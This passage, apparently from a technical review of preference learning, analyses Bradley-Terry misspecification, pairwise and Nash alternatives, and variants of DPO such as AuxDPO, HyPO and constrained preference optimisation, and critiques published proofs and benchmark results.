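$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The mean squared distance from $f$ to the closest set of reward gaps is $\mathcal{I}/3$. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most ¼, so an error of $e$ in a gap raises the expected loss by at most $e^2/8$. The false assumption therefore raises the expected loss by at most $\mathcal{I}/24$, and by at least $a^2\mathcal{I}/6$ if all true and predicted probabilities lie between $a$ and $1-a$.

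In the two-thirds cycle, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.96, and the bounds are 0.018 and 0.040. The actual error is 0.038, close to the upper bound. A larger network cannot reduce this error, because it comes from giving each response a single score. The theory excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave the problem of estimating the triangle-curl in practice to future work, so developers cannot yet easily tell how much error the assumption causes on real data.

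### Keeping the model or modelling preferences directly

The main argument for the Bradley-Terry model is that it gives each response one score, so developers can rank any number of responses and train a policy on the result. When the model holds, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters given enough suitable comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* cites many proofs of this.

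Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn accurate preference probabilities from the usual single comparison per response if the reward is a smooth enough function of the response's features. They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary if a developer needs only the order of the responses, because an ordinary classifier can learn that too. However, order alone is not enough for KL-penalised training.

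The alternative is to model the preference probability directly, with a score $s(y,y')$ for each pair. The only restriction is $s(y,y') = -s(y',y)$, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) identifies as the property that lets such models represent cycles. For example, if responses A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle and the score is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one response to the other, each response beats the next with probability two thirds.

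*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model of this kind on four sets of cycles built from UltraFeedback ratings, with 216 to 363 examples in each. One response might beat a second on honesty, while the second might beat a third on helpfulness. These tests show whether a model can represent a cycle, but not how often annotators produce one.

Nash learning from human feedback trains without a reward. It treats alignment as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. In the two-group example, it always produces A, which wins a majority against each alternative. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has optimal worst-case welfare guarantees, but in the two-group example A has a lower average reward than B.

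Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, accept that no single score can capture cycles, but object that pairwise models abandon reward modelling. Pairwise models also lose a protection against overshoot. In a three-way cycle, conflicting labels hold the Bradley-Terry gaps at zero, but a flexible pairwise model can fit each label separately and push all three scores to infinity. It therefore needs soft labels or a penalty at least as much as a reward model does.

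### A policy that cannot express the true reward

DPO can also fail when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the labels are unlimited. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies policies with too few parameters to represent every possible reward. DPO then finds the reward closest to the true one that the policy can express, with closeness depending on how often each pair occurs in the data.

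In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(A) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)=\frac1Z.$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and produces each response a third of the time. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so A can gain on C only if B loses to it. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets $\beta\theta$ to 1 to match their true gap. The results at $\beta = 1$ are:

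| Training | $\theta$ | Probability of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 1.0 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all pairs | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| KL-penalised training on the true reward | −1.0 | 67% | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO nearly eliminates the best response and does worse than no training. The gap between A and C is exactly at its target, so a regulariser that prevents overshoot would not help. The reference policy produces every response equally often, so poor coverage does not cause the failure.

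Mohri and Zhong identify another problem with limited models, which is that a nearly optimal loss does not guarantee the right order. Suppose a network can separate two nearly identical responses by at most 0.01 units of reward. If the label prefers the first response, the network's loss is 0.688 with the right order and 0.698 with the wrong one. They prove that a margin fixes this, and scale it to the difference in meaning between the responses. But like the offsets described earlier, a margin protects the order of the rewards and makes their size less accurate.

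Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each labelled response. A penalty discourages these numbers from changing the policy that KL-penalised training would choose. In the example, they can raise the implicit rewards of A and B equally, which lets the loss fit the true rewards with $\theta = -0.5$ at $\beta = 1$. This moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only half the distance to the exact optimum, because the method relies on an approximation for large $\beta$.

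In a large model, strictly enforcing AuxDPO's penalty may reduce the method to DPO. The penalty is zero only if the gradients of the labelled responses, weighted by the added numbers, sum to zero. When a model has far more parameters than there are labelled responses, this usually requires every added number to be zero. Any benefit over DPO must then come from enforcing the penalty loosely.

The reported gains are nonetheless large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. The experiments did not include KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether AuxDPO came closer to that method's solution.

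### Does DPO need a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published in May, argue that DPO matches KL-penalised training only if the optimal policy already ranks each pair correctly. Let $\ell_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ be a policy's log-odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one, and let $\Delta r$ be the true reward gap. The argument runs as follows:

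1. The KL-penalised optimum satisfies $\ell_{\pi^*} = \ell_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$.
2. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the preference probability is $\sigma(\Delta r)$.
3. DPO replaces $\Delta r$ with $\beta(\ell_{\pi^*} - \ell_{\text{ref}})$, which assumes that $\ell_{\pi^*}$ is positive.
4. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by at least $\Delta r/\beta$ nats, $\ell_{\pi^*}$ is not positive.

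They conclude that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if $\ell_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair.

The third premise is false, because rearranging the first gives $\Delta r = \beta(\ell_{\pi^*}-\ell_{\text{ref}})$ whatever the sign of $\ell_{\pi^*}$. In the earlier 8-of-10 example at $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 nats and the optimum still favours it by 6.1. Substituting these values gives $0.1 \times (-6.1+20) = 1.39$, the correct reward gap.

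Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution holds for either sign. They say the condition is instead needed for the two objectives to agree, because the DPO loss always falls as $\ell_\pi$ rises, while the KL-penalised optimum is finite. But this is the infinite-gap argument for pairs with one label, and it applies equally when the reference policy favours the preferred response.

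The proof of "if and only if" changes the labels halfway through. It uses labels that follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient, but counts only labels for the preferred response to show that it is necessary. For the 8-of-10 pair, widening the gap from 1.39 to 1.59 lowers the average loss on the eight labels for the preferred response from 0.223 to 0.186, but raises the average over all ten from 0.500 to 0.504. The reference policy's ranking doesn't affect these figures, because the loss depends only on $\ell_\pi - \ell_{\text{ref}}$.

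DPO has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective for any reference policy that gives every response some probability, provided the policy is flexible enough and there are enough labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two optima differ for any such reference policy when each pair has only one label.

Yang and colleagues are right that this optimum can favour the rejected response, but that is a limitation of the KL-penalised objective itself. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly warns that penalising every departure from the reference policy can limit performance.

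They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. However, the rewards in their calculation justify an average shift of only 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a preference probability of 50.5%, so the rewards were probably not on the log-odds scale. If every pair had a target gap of 1.39 instead, the share of violations would be closer to a third, assuming the reference log-odds are roughly normally distributed. A violation is also not always harmful. The probability of a whole response depends heavily on its length, so a good long answer is often less probable than a poor short one.

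### Pushing harder against the reference policy

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same problem "premature satisfaction". If $\beta = 1$ and the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are −3 under the reference policy and −1 under the policy being trained, the weight on DPO's gradient for that pair has dropped to 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected response. A better reference policy only partly helps, because even one trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

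Their method, HyPO, replaces $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0,\ell_{\text{ref}})$. In the 20-nat example, with eight labels for A and two for B, the loss is minimised when the policy favours A by 11.5 nats. The implicit reward gap is then 3.15, well above the target of 1.39. HyPO is designed to overshoot the target on pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly, which corrects the ranking. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on their benchmarks.

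Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds a reward for positive log-odds to the KL-penalised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}[\ell_\pi].$$

To obtain a loss, they derive the conditions for the optimum and approximate the optimal policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. The result is DPO with a margin:

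$$-\log\sigma\left(m - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

They state that the gap settles at the target plus the margin. But the margin acts like an offset, so the gap settles below that sum when annotators disagree, and it has no finite limit when a pair has only one label. Their theorem guarantees the right order on every labelled pair if $\gamma$ is large enough, but no model can match every label if the data contain the same pair labelled in both directions.

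The margin as printed is also unusable for ordinary responses. For the average preferred response in the earlier GPT-2 experiment, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would be around $10^{107}$, yet Yang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.25$. They presumably used rescaled probabilities, such as an average per token, which the derivation does not cover. A second version, with a hard constraint on the log-odds, avoids these reciprocals, but they did not test it.

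With an ordinary reference policy, the gains were modest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% when trained with DPO and 25.9% with SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO.

The method's advantage was clearer when the reference policy was poor. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs with correct labels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

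| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | Constrained preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A margin evidently helps a policy recover from a bad start. But DPO's win rate did not fall steadily as violations increased, and the spoiled models had learned to write worse responses in general, so the results do not show that the condition explains DPO's weakness. With the original reference policy and the same judge, the adaptive margin scored 34.0%, while a clipped reference like HyPO's scored 23.9%. This favours the adaptive margin, although Yang and colleagues used the value of $\gamma$ that scored highest on this benchmark.
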